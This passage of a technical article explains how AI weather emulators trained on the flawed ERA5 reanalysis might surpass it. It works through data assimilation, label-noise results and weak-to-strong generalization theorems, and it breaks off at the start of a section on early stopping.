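# When learned models surpass the imperfect data that trained them: weather emulators and weak-to-strong generalization

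## Reanalyses, weather emulators and what it means to surpass a teacher

An AI weather model is a neural network trained on decades of past weather to predict future weather. Its developers do not write the equations of atmospheric physics into it. Since about 2022, such models have matched or beaten the physics-based forecasts of the leading weather centres on many standard scores. They run in a few minutes on a single chip, while a physics-based forecast uses roughly a thousand processors.

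AI weather models learn from a reconstruction of past weather. Instruments sample the atmosphere only at scattered places and times, so forecasting centres combine the measurements with short forecasts from a physics-based model and store the result on a regular grid. Meteorologists call this product a reanalysis. Most AI weather models train on ERA5, the reanalysis by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body that also issues daily forecasts. ERA5 contains errors, some of them well documented. In research on other neural networks, models trained on another model's faulty answers have sometimes turned out more accurate than the model that supplied them. This gives some reason to doubt that a model trained on ERA5 must reproduce its errors and can do no better than the data. Whether an AI weather model can end up closer to the real atmosphere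 than ERA5 is hard to answer, partly because people mean several different things by the question.

### How ECMWF produces ERA5

ERA5 describes the atmosphere hour by hour from January 1940 onwards, on a grid with points about 31 km apart and 137 vertical levels, according to ECMWF's fact table. For the whole period, ECMWF runs the same version of its physics-based model, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), that it used for daily forecasting during most of 2016. It produces the reanalysis in 12-hour windows, from 09 to 21 UTC and from 21 to 09 UTC. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure.

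Before any new measurement comes in, ECMWF already has an estimate of the atmosphere, called the background forecast. The IFS produces it by starting from the finished state for 18 UTC in the previous window and running forward into the new one, so it contains information from earlier observations.

The system then takes in the observations for the window. ERA5 used about 0.75 million observations a day in 1979 and about 24 million a day by January 2019. Most are satellite radiances, measurements of the radiation reaching an instrument at particular wavelengths. The rest come from weather balloons, aircraft, ships, buoys and land stations. The system discards values that are too far from the background forecast and data from instruments with known faults.

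The correction itself, data assimilation, uses a method with the name 4D-Var. An algorithm searches for the state at 21 UTC from which the IFS, run forward through the window, best agrees with the background forecast and with the observations at the times and places where instruments made them. "Best" means the smallest value of a cost function. Without the terms that deal with instrument bias, it reads

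J(δx) = ½ δxᵀ B⁻¹ δx + ½ dᵀ R⁻¹ d.

Here δx is the change to the background state, d is the set of remaining differences between the observations and their simulated equivalents, and the matrices B and R describe the expected errors of the background and of the observations. With one variable and one measurement, the minimum is a weighted average of the background and the measurement. If the background gives 10 °C and a thermometer reads 12 °C, and both have a typical error of 1 °C, the minimum is at 11 °C. If the thermometer's typical error is 2 °C, the minimum moves to 10.4 °C. ERA5 does this for the whole globe at once, and estimates B partly from ten parallel assimilation runs at half the resolution.

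Finally, the IFS runs from the corrected 21 UTC state to the end of the window, and the hourly fields from that run become the analyses. According to ECMWF's documentation, all the observations in a window help determine all the analyses in it, so the analysis for midnight draws on measurements made as late as 09 UTC.

Within a window, the physics of the IFS carries one upper-air analysis to the next, but between windows, new observations shift the whole trajectory. This matters for anything trained on these data. The shift is sometimes visible where two windows meet, and the Climate Data Guide's *ERA5 atmospheric reanalysis* page reports small systematic jumps at 10 and 22 UTC in near-surface winds and some other variables.

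### What the observations constrain

ERA5 is most reliable for upper-air temperature, wind and surface pressure. Balloons and aircraft measure the temperature and wind directly, stations and ships measure the pressure, and satellites fill in much of the rest, more densely in recent decades than in early ones. But in regions with few instruments, the analysis stays closer to the background forecast and so keeps more of the IFS's faults.

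ERA5's rainfall totals come only from short forecasts that the IFS launches at 06 and 18 UTC, and no later step corrects them against rain gauges. In *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026) describe a "model-of-a-model" dependency, in which an AI system that learns rainfall from ERA5 learns the output of another model's physics. This is slightly too strong, because ERA5 assimilates satellite data that respond to rain and, since 2009, combined radar and gauge estimates over the United States, and these influence the state from which the short forecasts start. For most of the world, however, the amount of rain in ERA5 is what the IFS computed from that state.

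Surface fields fall in between. ERA5 assimilates 10-metre wind measurements over the sea but rejects those over land, and a separate, simpler scheme adjusts 2-metre air temperature. Surface heat fluxes and wind gusts come from the short forecasts. ERA5 can represent one variable much better than another within the same event, as it did for Storm Lothar, which crossed western Europe on 26 December 1999. Hersbach and colleagues found that ERA5's minimum pressure was about 5 hPa too high at 09 UTC but within 1 hPa of the reported value at 10 and 11 UTC. The strongest gusts in ERA5 reached 42 metres per second, while instruments in the Black Forest recorded 59. Part of that gap is probably representativeness error, the difference between a measurement at one exposed point and the average over a grid box.

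Even a well-observed variable can carry a persistent error. 4D-Var assumes that the background forecast has no systematic bias, and if there is one, the correction may remove only part of it. The IFS version behind ERA5 has a cold bias in the lower stratosphere. From 1 January 2000, ERA5 uses a version of B that spreads the influence of each observation over a shorter distance, so the sparse measurements there corrected less of the bias. ECMWF later re-ran the years 2000 to 2006 and released them separately as ERA5.1. ERA5's uncertainty estimate captures little of this kind of error, because the spread among its ten parallel runs mostly reflects random error.

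### How an emulator learns and runs

Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a typical emulator, meaning a learned model that reproduces how a reanalysis evolves from one time step to the next. *GraphCast* (2022) describes a network that receives two ERA5 states six hours apart and outputs the state six hours after the second. Each state consists of temperature, wind, humidity and geopotential (in effect, the height of a pressure surface) on 37 levels, plus five surface fields, at every point of a quarter-degree grid. Training uses data from 1979 to 2017 and adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a weighted average of the squared differences between its output and the ERA5 state for that time. The network receives no raw observations, so satellite and balloon measurements affect it only through their influence on ERA5.

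To forecast further ahead, the emulator runs on its own output. The predicted state for hour 6 becomes an input for predicting hour 12, and so on, reaching ten days in 40 steps. Small errors can build up over these steps, so the developers also train the network on chains of up to three days, computing the loss against ERA5 along the way.

ECMWF has built an emulator, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and has run it operationally since February 2025. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of training. The network first learns single six-hour steps from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2022. It then trains on chains of these steps that grow from 6 to 72 hours, with targets taken from the analyses ECMWF made for its daily forecasts between 2016 and 2022. Those analyses come from newer and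 finer versions of the IFS than the one used for ERA5. Temperature, wind, humidity and pressure are both inputs and outputs. Rainfall, snowfall and cloud cover are outputs only, so an error in predicted rain does not feed directly into the next step.

### Teacher, student and truth

Machine-learning researchers call the source of the training targets the teacher and the model trained on them the student. Here the teacher is ERA5 (for AIFS, also the operational analyses), and the student is the emulator. The truth is the actual atmosphere, averaged over each grid box. *GraphCast* makes the same distinction between the true state of the weather, the data that represent it and the model that learns from the data. The IFS is none of these three, which causes a good deal of confusion. It helped to produce ERA5, but millions of observations a day corrected its output towards the real weather.

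The language of teachers and students connects the weather case to AI safety research on weak-to-strong generalization, the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model. People may have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are, and researchers can study a version of that problem now by having a weak model teach a strong one. In these experiments, they usually have the correct labels but withhold them from the student, so they can measure how far it has surpassed its teacher. Meteorologists have no equivalent set of correct labels. A weather emulator also depends on ERA5 for both its starting state and its training target. And ERA5 is not obviously weaker than the emulator, since it has access to measurements that the emulator never receives.

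### Three claims

Write z(t) for the true state at time t, a(t) for the ERA5 analysis, F for one step of the emulator and M for the same interval in a physics-based model. (F really takes two successive states, which changes nothing below.) "The student surpasses its teacher" can then mean any of these:

- The forecast claim: from comparable starting analyses, repeated steps of F end nearer to the later true state than repeated steps of M.
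- The state claim: the emulator's output for time t lies nearer to z(t) than a(t) does.
- The rule claim: from one and the same true state z(t), F leads to a point nearer the next true state than M does.

Only the state claim pits the student against ERA5 itself. The other two have the physics-based model as the opponent.

By 2026, it is hard to dispute that emulators forecast many variables better than physics-based models do. *GraphCast* reports better scores than HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast, on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, level and lead time (the interval between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes). *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024) reports errors about 10% lower than those of the IFS through most of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. At long lead times over the Northern Hemisphere, AIFS forecasts kept a given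 level of skill more than 12 hours longer than IFS forecasts did. AIFS was also more accurate at the surface, whether the forecasts were compared with station measurements or with analyses.

An emulator can beat the IFS without surpassing its teacher, ERA5. Suppose the IFS moves tropical cyclones too slowly. In each assimilation window, observations correct the storms' positions, so the sequence of analyses keeps pace with the weather even though the IFS on its own would fall behind. With states at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, the step from 00 to 06 lies inside one window and mostly reflects how the IFS evolves, while the step from 06 to 12 crosses into the next window and includes a correction. A network trained on both kinds of step can learn the physics of the IFS together with the average correction. It would then beat the IFS simply by imitating ERA5 well, and its forecasts would fall somewhere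 between the two in quality.

The cyclone results for AIFS fit this reading. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS makes much smaller errors in storm position than the IFS, largely because its storms lag less. However, it also makes storms too weak, more so than the IFS does. They suggest two causes. Cyclones are already too weak in ERA5 and the operational analyses, so AIFS may inherit this error. AIFS also smooths its fields as the forecast proceeds, which would add an error that the targets do not contain.

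Smoothing also complicates the rule claim. A squared-error score penalizes a sharp storm in the wrong place twice, once where the storm should have been and once where it should not. A blurred forecast is penalized less. AIFS forecasts do vary less than those of the IFS, so some of their advantage in squared error may come from smoothing uncertain details rather than from predicting the atmosphere's motion better. Smoothing can't be the full explanation, because the cyclone tracks improved too. But nobody can start both models from the true state z(t), so the evidence for the rule claim on the real atmosphere is only indirect.

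### Why good forecasts do not settle the state claim

Most published scores use an analysis as the reference. *GraphCast* evaluates the emulator against ERA5 and HRES against HRES's own analysis, which is a sensible way to avoid penalising either system for its starting point. But when ERA5 is the reference, its error is zero by definition, so no forecast can score better than ERA5. Suppose the true temperature in a grid box is 20 °C, ERA5 has 21 °C and a physics-based forecast gives 24 °C. An emulator that gives 20 °C is exactly right, while one that gives 22 °C has twice ERA5's error. Both differ from ERA5 by 1 °C, so they get the same score and beat the physics-based forecast by the same margin.

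At short lead times, the choice of reference can change which model scores better. When Lang and colleagues used ECMWF's analyses as the reference, AIFS scored worse than the IFS one day ahead for some variables, such as wind at the 850 hPa level outside the tropics. That deficit disappeared when they used balloon measurements instead. They suggest that the IFS forecasts and the analyses share errors for some time after the forecast starts, which would make the IFS look more accurate than it is. The state claim is about these short lead times, since a forecast has the best chance of rivalling an analysis before its own errors have grown.

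ERA5 also has more information than an emulator, because it uses observations from the moment it describes and from several hours after it. *GraphCast* puts this look-ahead at three to nine hours, depending on the time of day. A six-hour emulator forecast for midnight UTC starts from the ERA5 states for 12 and 18 UTC. Both come from the window that closes at 21 UTC, so no later measurement can have influenced the forecast. The ERA5 analysis for midnight also uses the next 12 hours of observations, up to 09 UTC. To come closer to the truth than that analysis, the emulator has to make up for the missing observations with what it learned from other days.

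The comparison is harder to interpret for a forecast valid at 06 UTC. The emulator starts from the ERA5 states for 18 UTC and midnight, and the midnight state already reflects measurements made up to 09 UTC, three hours after the time being forecast. A retrospective experiment that starts from ERA5 can therefore give the emulator information that no live forecast would have, so a good result at 06 UTC is weaker evidence of the emulator's skill than it seems.

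More information usually improves an estimate, but not always. If the error covariances B or R are wrong, or an observation has the wrong timestamp, assimilation can pull the analysis away from the truth, and an emulator that has learned how weather typically develops may be closer. *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature Identified Using GraphCast* (Christensen, Barker and colleagues, 2026) traces one such case over Ethiopia. An emulator could also surpass ERA5 on rainfall, because ERA5's rainfall is itself a forecast. The value for the hour before 18 UTC comes from the forecast launched at 06 UTC, whose starting state includes no observations made after 09 UTC. ERA5's advantage over the emulator is therefore much smaller for rainfall than for pressure or upper-air wind.

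Testing the state claim therefore requires measurements from outside both systems, which are surprisingly scarce. Hersbach and colleagues warn that the close fit between ERA5's analyses and the observations it assimilated is not independent evidence of quality, because assimilation pulls the analyses towards those observations. They consider the fit of the background forecast, before the new data are added, more informative but still not fully independent. For ocean waves, they could use buoys as a separate check, because ERA5 takes its wave heights from satellite altimeters.

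## What a model trained on flawed targets learns in principle

Some of what an emulator can do about ERA5's errors follows from its training objective alone. *Noise2Noise* (Lehtinen, Munkberg et al., 2018) introduces the long-established statistics behind this with a set of unreliable readings of a room's temperature. The mean of the readings is the number with the smallest average squared distance from them. If the readings scatter evenly around the true temperature, the mean of many readings is much closer to it than a typical single reading.

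### The average target for given inputs

Squared-error training makes a network do the same thing separately for every set of inputs. Let x be the inputs (for GraphCast, two ERA5 states), z the true value at the forecast time and y the target. The target's error is e, so y = z + e. Different targets can follow the same x, because x does not fix the later weather exactly and because e varies. For any output f(x),

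E[(y − f(x))² | x] = Var(y | x) + (E[y | x] − f(x))².

Here E[· | x] is the average over all cases with the inputs x, and Var(y | x) is the variance of the targets in those cases. The network has no influence on that variance. All it can do is bring f(x) closer to E[y | x], and since y = z + e, the best possible output is

f*(x) = E[z | x] + E[e | x].

The best student outputs the average truth given its inputs plus the average target error given its inputs, b(x). The rest of the error, r = e − b(x), averages to zero for every x, so it cancels. But b(x) passes into the output in full, as inherited error. If ERA5 is half a degree too warm at some place every morning, that error is part of b, whereas a one-off error from an unlucky scatter of balloon readings is mostly part of r.

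The training data contain only the sum of truth and error. Li and Cai (2026) note in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that one can add any function to the truth and subtract it from the errors without changing the labels. A low training loss therefore can't show whether an output of 15.5 °C is correct or half a degree too high.

Real networks only approximate the best student, but there is good evidence that weather models do average. Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, started ten AI weather models from ERA5 on 30 dates. An average over possible futures should lack the small-scale detail in which those futures differ, and lose more of it as lead time grows. All seven models trained with squared error behaved this way, although their architectures had little in common. Their forecasts of 500 hPa height had less than half of ERA5's energy at wavelengths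 below about 500 km after five days, and below about 1,300 km after fifteen. The three models trained with other objectives kept their fine detail. The study used ERA5 as the reference throughout, so it supports the averaging but cannot test whether the models inherit b(x).

### When the student is closer to the truth than its target

Two more quantities are needed to compare the student with its target. Let u be the unpredictable weather, the typical amount by which the truth differs from E[z | x], and let s be the student's own error from imperfect training. If s is unrelated to the bias, the squares add:

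student's mean squared error = u² + s² + b²

target's mean squared error = r² + b².

Suppose a temperature target has a random error of 1.0 K and a constant bias of 0.5 K. Its root-mean-square error is √(1.00 + 0.25) = 1.12 K. A student inherits the full bias and adds 0.3 K of its own error. If unpredictable weather contributes another 0.8 K, the student's total error is √(0.64 + 0.09 + 0.25) = 0.99 K, which is lower than the target's. If unpredictable weather contributes 2.0 K instead, the student's error is 2.08 K, which is higher than the target's.

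The bias appears in both sums, so it has no effect on which of the two is closer to the truth. The student is closer when u² + s² is smaller than r², which in this example means less than 0.95 K of unpredictable weather. Unpredictable weather grows with lead time, while r, a property of the target, stays the same. Garg and colleagues put the doubling time of the fastest-growing errors at roughly 1.5 to 2 days, a rate at which 0.8 K becomes 0.95 K within 9 to 12 hours. Perfect training would remove s, but that only raises the limit to 1.0 K. So however good the training, a forecast can beat its target only at short lead times, though how short may differ between a shower and a slow, continent-sized pressure pattern.

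For well-observed variables, the example probably overstates the student's advantage. If an assimilation system combines a forecast with an error of 0.8 K and an independent thermometer reading with an error of 1.0 K, and weights them correctly, the result has an error of 0.62 K. The student can surpass its targets only where assimilation falls short of this ideal, for instance because the system's physics-based model is worse than the emulator, or where assimilation barely corrects the variable, as with rainfall.

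### Experiments with noisy images and wrong labels

Lehtinen and colleagues tested on photographs whether random errors in the targets cancel out. They added random noise separately to the input image and the target image, so the network had to turn one noisy copy into another. The network could not predict the noise in the target, and the training loss did not fall. Yet on clean test images it scored 31.61 decibels (higher means closer to the clean picture), against 31.63 for a network trained on clean targets. Noise that was correlated between neighbouring pixels, as ERA5's errors are between neighbouring grid points, slowed the training but lowered the final score by at most 0.1 decibels.

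They also asked how best to divide a fixed total of 2,000 exposures. Training on 1,000 scenes with two noisy shots each gave better results than training on 100 scenes, each with one noisy shot and a clean average of 19 others. This somewhat supports training on decades of imperfect reanalysis rather than on a small set of excellent data, provided that the errors are of a kind that cancels out on average.

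The averaging removes real variation as readily as error. *Disentangling Internal and Forced Climate Variability with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) uses this by treating the climate's natural fluctuations as noise, so the network outputs the response to outside influences such as greenhouse gases.

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) found a similar tolerance in image classification a year before *Noise2Noise*. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, they added 100 randomly labelled copies for every correctly labelled image of a handwritten digit. Only about 11% of the labels were then correct, and each wrong digit made up just under 10%. The best network still classified 91% of the test images correctly. Networks needed more correct labels as the noise increased. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels per correct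 one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

Classifiers can also stay accurate when the label errors are systematic. When Rolnick and colleagues concentrated the false labels on particular wrong digits, accuracy hardly changed until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the correct one. A classifier only has to find the most probable label, so a systematic error does no harm until it changes which label is most probable. In squared-error regression, however, the model reproduces even a small bias in its targets.

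Later theory supports the experiments. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that suitable networks with enough data reach the best possible accuracy if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes and affect fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and Rolnick and colleagues had tested up to 89%. *Label Noise* (2024) covers errors that depend on the image, and proves that training as if the labels were correct comes close to the best worst-case guarantee of any method.

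### Errors shared by the input and the target

Lehtinen and colleagues knew the noise would cancel because they added it to the inputs and the targets separately. *Self-Supervised Learning from Noisy and Incomplete Data* (2026) states the two conditions: the target's noise must average to zero, and it must be independent of the input's noise. An emulator's inputs and targets both come from ERA5's assimilation system, so it is doubtful that their noise is independent.

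A small calculation shows what sharing does. Suppose a temperature anomaly (a departure from normal) is typically 2 K in size and lasts from one time step to the next. The input and the target each record it with an error of 1 K, and the two errors have a correlation ρ. The best linear student multiplies its input by (4 + ρ)/5. With independent errors the multiplier is 0.8, and the output is off by 0.89 K, which is better than the target. With ρ = 0.5 the output is off by 0.92 K. With ρ = 1 the multiplier is 1, so the student copies its input and is off by exactly 1 K. (A multiplier below 1 also shrinks large anomalies. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) found this effect in neural networks and argues that greater complexity does not protect against it.)

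In practice, the errors in a model's input and target can be closely related or nearly uncorrelated. In the radio-channel problem of *Attention-Aided MMSE with Ridge Denoising* (2026), part of the noisy target is identical to the input, so a model can lower the ordinary loss by copying. For pairs of photographs of the same scene, *Noise2Noise Revisited* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.026 between the errors of the two shots, although 11 of the 160 scenes exceeded 0.2. Measuring this correlation requires a clean reference for every pair, so nobody can repeat the check across ERA5.

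The input and target are certain to share some errors when both come from the same assimilation window, because a single run of the IFS produces them. *GenCast* (2023), which presents Google DeepMind's model for generating many possible forecasts, notes that steps within a window vary less than steps into the next one. The model uses 12-hour steps so that the target always comes from a new window. This reduces the shared error, but a bias that persists from window to window remains.

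The hour of the day can also make an error predictable. *HourGlass* (Clare, Gahlen and colleagues, 2026) fills in the hours between six-hourly forecasts with a network whose inputs include the local time. When trained on ERA5, the network reproduced the artificial jumps between assimilation windows. The researchers then switched to training on unbroken 18-hour stretches of IFS forecasts. *FlowCast-ODE* (2025), another hourly model, also shows sudden increases in forecast error at the window boundaries.

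Bach (2026), in *Analysis increments for model bias diagnosis and correction*, works out how a model's bias persists through data assimilation. In the simplest case, a physics-based model adds a warm error of 0.2 K between analyses, and each analysis moves the state a fraction *K* of the way towards unbiased observations. The bias settles where the correction balances the added error, which leaves a bias of 0.2 × (1 − *K*)/*K* in the analyses. If the observations get half the weight, the remaining bias is 0.2 K. If they are sparse and get a fifth, it is 0.8 K, four times what the model adds between analyses.

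A student that trains on such analyses finds the same 0.8 K bias in its inputs and its targets, so training does not reward removing it. More data of the same kind may not help. Bach proves that, when the dynamics are linear, a constant shift in quantities that no instrument detects leaves every observation unchanged, so no method can find it from the observations alone. The atmosphere is not linear, and air that is too warm would generally develop differently, so the bias might leave a trace that a better method could use. But training an emulator with ERA5 as its only target does little to reward finding that trace. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) trained a hybrid of physics and machine learning on a physics-based model's analyses. As this reasoning predicts, the analyses then made with the hybrid were just as vulnerable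 to large surface-pressure biases from that model's simplified terrain.

Errors in the starting state and in the model can also offset each other, so a close fit to ERA5 is hard to interpret. Vonich and Hakim (2026), in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, describe an earlier experiment in which they adjusted GraphCast's starting states to bring its forecasts closer to ERA5, cutting the ten-day forecast error by 86% on average. When they gave the same states to Pangu-Weather, another emulator, its error fell by 21% at best. Many of the adjustments had probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than corrected the starting state.

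Whether an error counts as predictable depends partly on the student. Chemists train networks to imitate quantum-mechanical calculations, which can be run at lower precision to save time. The resulting error is a fixed function of the atoms' positions, so in principle a network could learn it perfectly. But *Application-specific machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2025) reports that networks trained on low-precision results generally agreed better with the highest-precision results than with low-precision ones. The errors apparently varied too irregularly for the networks to fit. Li and Cai give an exact version for linear students. In their example, the teachers have an average squared error of 5 in two cases, while the student has an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest errors.

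### Too little data and memorised targets

Even independent errors cancel only over many cases. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives an exact formula for a linear student with d adjustable coefficients and n training examples:

expected squared error = δᵀΣδ + τ² d/(n − d − 1).

Here δ is the teacher's systematic error, Σ describes how the inputs vary, and τ² is the variance of the teacher's random error. The systematic part stays the same as n grows, while the random part falls to about τ²/20 with 21 examples per coefficient. With only about two examples per coefficient, the random part equals τ², so the student is no more accurate than the teacher.

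The same formula shows when a smooth but biased teacher is better than noisy, unbiased measurements. In an example with 100 coefficients, the measurements have a noise variance of 1, and the teacher has a noise variance of 0.25 and a systematic squared error of 0.01. The teacher's labels are better to train on up to about 7,600 examples, after which the measurements are better. Reanalysis is similar to the teacher, and raw observations to the measurements, although no one has numbers this precise for them.

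A student that memorises its training set reproduces each target exactly, including its random error, so on those dates it cannot be closer to the truth than ERA5. Its performance on new dates is harder to predict. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, of which 1,400 were cars with random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at the real task as they memorised the cars, while large, deep ones did best after they had fitted every random label. Stopping training early does not always help, because in the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) networks memorised the wrong labels before they fitted the right ones. Both studies concern classification, where a memorised error does harm only if it changes the predicted class.

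Current weather models are unlikely to memorise their training data wholesale. GraphCast has 37 million weights, according to Garg and colleagues, about as many as the values in 36 global maps of a single variable on its grid. Its training record has some 57,000 six-hourly states, each with about 200 such maps. A network of that size is too small to store the random details of individual days, but it can easily learn errors that recur.

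### Other training objectives

A model trained with absolute error learns the median of its targets rather than the mean. Lehtinen and colleagues covered photographs with random text and trained networks on pairs of these images. With squared error, the output drifted towards the grey average colour of the text, but with absolute error the network recovered the original colour, because text covered any given pixel less than half the time. The same would apply to an error that occurs only on some days, such as the one Christensen and colleagues traced over Ethiopia. A student trained with squared error would reproduce part of the error on every similar day. One trained with absolute error would be largely unaffected if the error were present on a minority of those days, but would learn it if it were present on most of them.

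Generative models are trained to reproduce the whole range of possible targets. *HourGlass* and the ensemble version of AIFS use the continuous ranked probability score, which rewards a set of forecasts for being close to the target and for differing from one another by the right amount. GenCast uses diffusion, which builds a forecast by removing noise in stages. With either method, an ideal model's forecasts have the same distribution as the targets. *Score Distillation Beyond Acceleration* (2025) points out that a diffusion model trained on corrupted images with the standard loss learns the distribution of corrupted images.

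In the temperature example, a perfect generative student would have a spread of √(0.64 + 1.00) = 1.28 K, although the weather is uncertain by only 0.8 K. If the random errors are independent of the weather, a single sample from the student has a root-mean-square error of 1.59 K, which is worse than the target's 1.12 K. Averaging many samples brings the error back to 0.94 K but does not remove the bias. A generative emulator could therefore surpass ERA5 through its ensemble mean even though each individual forecast looks as flawed as its targets.

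A model can learn a clean distribution from corrupted data, but only with extra information. *Noise-Robust Conditional Flow Matching* (2026) reviews methods for doing this, including one that assumes additive Gaussian noise and another that uses a small set of clean examples. ERA5's errors vary with place, variable and decade, and no error-free global fields exist to serve as clean examples.

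## Theorems on when a student beats a weaker teacher

Averaging removes an error only if the error varies between cases with the same inputs. In most work on weak-to-strong generalization, the teacher is another model that always gives the same answer to the same input. Its error is therefore a fixed function of the input, and averaging removes none of it. A student that could represent any function and was trained until it matched every label would copy its teacher. To do better, the student needs some limitation that makes the teacher's errors harder to copy than the truth. The theorems differ mainly in what that limitation is.

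### The misfit bound

The limitation in Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, is the range of functions the student can represent. Let z be the truth, y the teacher and f the trained student, each now a function of the input, and let D(p, q) be the average squared difference between two functions. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- The student's class, meaning the set of functions it can represent, is convex: it contains every weighted average of any two of its members.
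- The truth z belongs to this class.
- Training finds the member of the class closest to y, and this is f.

It follows that

D(f, z) ≤ D(y, z) − D(f, y).

The last term is the misfit, the average disagreement between the student's outputs and the teacher's labels after training. The student's error is lower than the teacher's by at least this amount.

The proof treats training as a projection of the teacher onto the class. Write ⟨p, q⟩ for the average product of two functions. Because the class is convex, it contains every point f + t(z − f) on the line from the student to the truth, for t between 0 and 1. None of these points is closer to y than f is, so

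t² D(f, z) + 2t ⟨z − f, f − y⟩ ≥ 0.

Dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero leaves ⟨z − f, f − y⟩ ≥ 0. Now split the step from teacher to truth into a step from teacher to student and a step from student to truth, and square it:

D(y, z) = D(f, y) + D(f, z) + 2⟨z − f, f − y⟩.

The last term cannot be negative, so D(y, z) is at least D(f, y) + D(f, z), which is the bound.

With only two inputs, a function is a pair of numbers, or a point in the plane. Suppose the truth is (3, 0), the teacher is (4, 1), and the student's class is the horizontal axis, so the student always outputs zero for the second input. Training the student to match the teacher gives the closest point on the axis, (4, 0). The teacher's squared error, summed over the two inputs, is 1 + 1 = 2. The student's is 1, and the misfit, the squared distance between student and teacher, is also 1. Training removes the teacher's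 error perpendicular to the axis and leaves the error along the axis unchanged.

The gain always equals the misfit when the class is a straight line, but it can be larger when the class has an edge. For example, if the class is only the part of the axis from 0 to 3.5, the student is at (3.5, 0) and its error is 0.25, well below the bound of 0.75.

The student gains because its class already encodes the fact that the truth lies on the axis. Charikar and colleagues have in mind large language models, which acquire useful internal features during pretraining. If fine-tuning adjusts only a final linear layer, the class is convex. In their synthetic experiments, with a two-layer weak network and an eight-layer strong one, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly. A second theorem covers the case where the truth lies a small squared distance ε outside the class and the student sees only n labels.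 This adds error terms that shrink like √ε and n^(−1/4), so making the sampling term ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many labels.

### Applying the bound to a weather emulator

GraphCast's squared-error loss and long training record suit the theorem, but even a guaranteed improvement in total weighted error could leave the forecasts worse for one variable or region.

The emulator's class is almost certainly not convex. When all the weights of a network can change, the average of two trained networks is usually a function that no single network of the same size can represent. Without convexity, a student can do worse than its teacher. If the student in the plane could represent only the points (3, 0) and (5, 1), it would choose (5, 1), which is closer to the teacher, and its squared error would be 5, compared with the teacher's 2.

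The assumption that the truth belongs to the class is a bigger problem, because today's weather does not fully determine tomorrow's. Li and Cai give an exact formula for a class that is a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent. The gain equals the squared size of the teacher's error outside the class, minus the squared distance from the class to the truth. If the truth in the example moves to (3, 2), the gain is 1 − 4 = −3. The teacher's squared error is still 2, but the student's is 5.

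The largest possible class for an emulator is all functions of its two ERA5 input states. The truth lies outside this class because of unpredictable weather, u, and the part of ERA5's error outside it is the random part, r. The formula then gives a gain of r² − u², which matches the conditional-average result, but the misfit is r² + u² if r and u are unrelated. In the earlier temperature example, r was 1.0 K and u was 0.8 K, so a perfectly trained student would have a misfit of 1.64 K² and a gain of only 0.36 K². If u were 2.0 K, the misfit would be 5 K² and the student would be 3 K² worse than its target. A large disagreement between an emulator and ERA5 is therefore not evidence of improvement, though one might infer that from the misfit bound alone.

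### Students without a convex class

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the bound to other losses, including cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. They also weakened the convexity assumption by making the student a weighted average of k models. The bound then holds up to an error that shrinks to zero as k grows. A forecasting centre could also average several emulators, but this version of the theorem covers classification, and averaging does not make the weather itself more predictable.

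Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, dropped both convexity and the requirement that the truth lie in the class. They average over all the teachers that could have resulted from different training data and random choices. For squared error, their inequality is

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit + ε,

where ε is twice the student's root-mean-square error multiplied by its root-mean-square distance from the "posterior mean teacher". This is the average of all the teachers that could have produced the same student. If the student matches that average, ε is zero and the gain equals the misfit. The student has then kept what the possible teachers have in common and dropped the peculiarities of the one that happened to train it.

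The inequality always holds, but it guarantees a gain only when ε is smaller than the misfit, and in practice nobody can compute the posterior mean teacher. Xu and colleagues give a case where ε vanishes. The teacher is a linear model whose coefficients have variance B, and a very wide student is trained on fewer labels than the teacher has coefficients. With 40 labels per 100 coefficients, the misfit approaches 0.6B. The student matches the teacher along the directions its labels cover and outputs almost zero along the others. This is a rather weak example of learning from a teacher, because its assumptions make the average teacher's output shrink to zero, so a model that always output zero would do even better than the student.

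They also fine-tuned GPT-2 and Qwen language models and found lower test losses when they averaged the labels from several weak teachers. ERA5's ten parallel assimilation runs are roughly equivalent to several possible teachers. An emulator close to their average would lose much of their random error but keep any bias from the physics-based model they share.

### Stopping before the student copies its teacher

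A student that could eventually copy its teacher may still beat it if training ends early enough. Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, show this for two-layer networks whose first layer has fixed random weights, so training adjusts only the output layer. The student is the same kind of network as the teacher but much wider.

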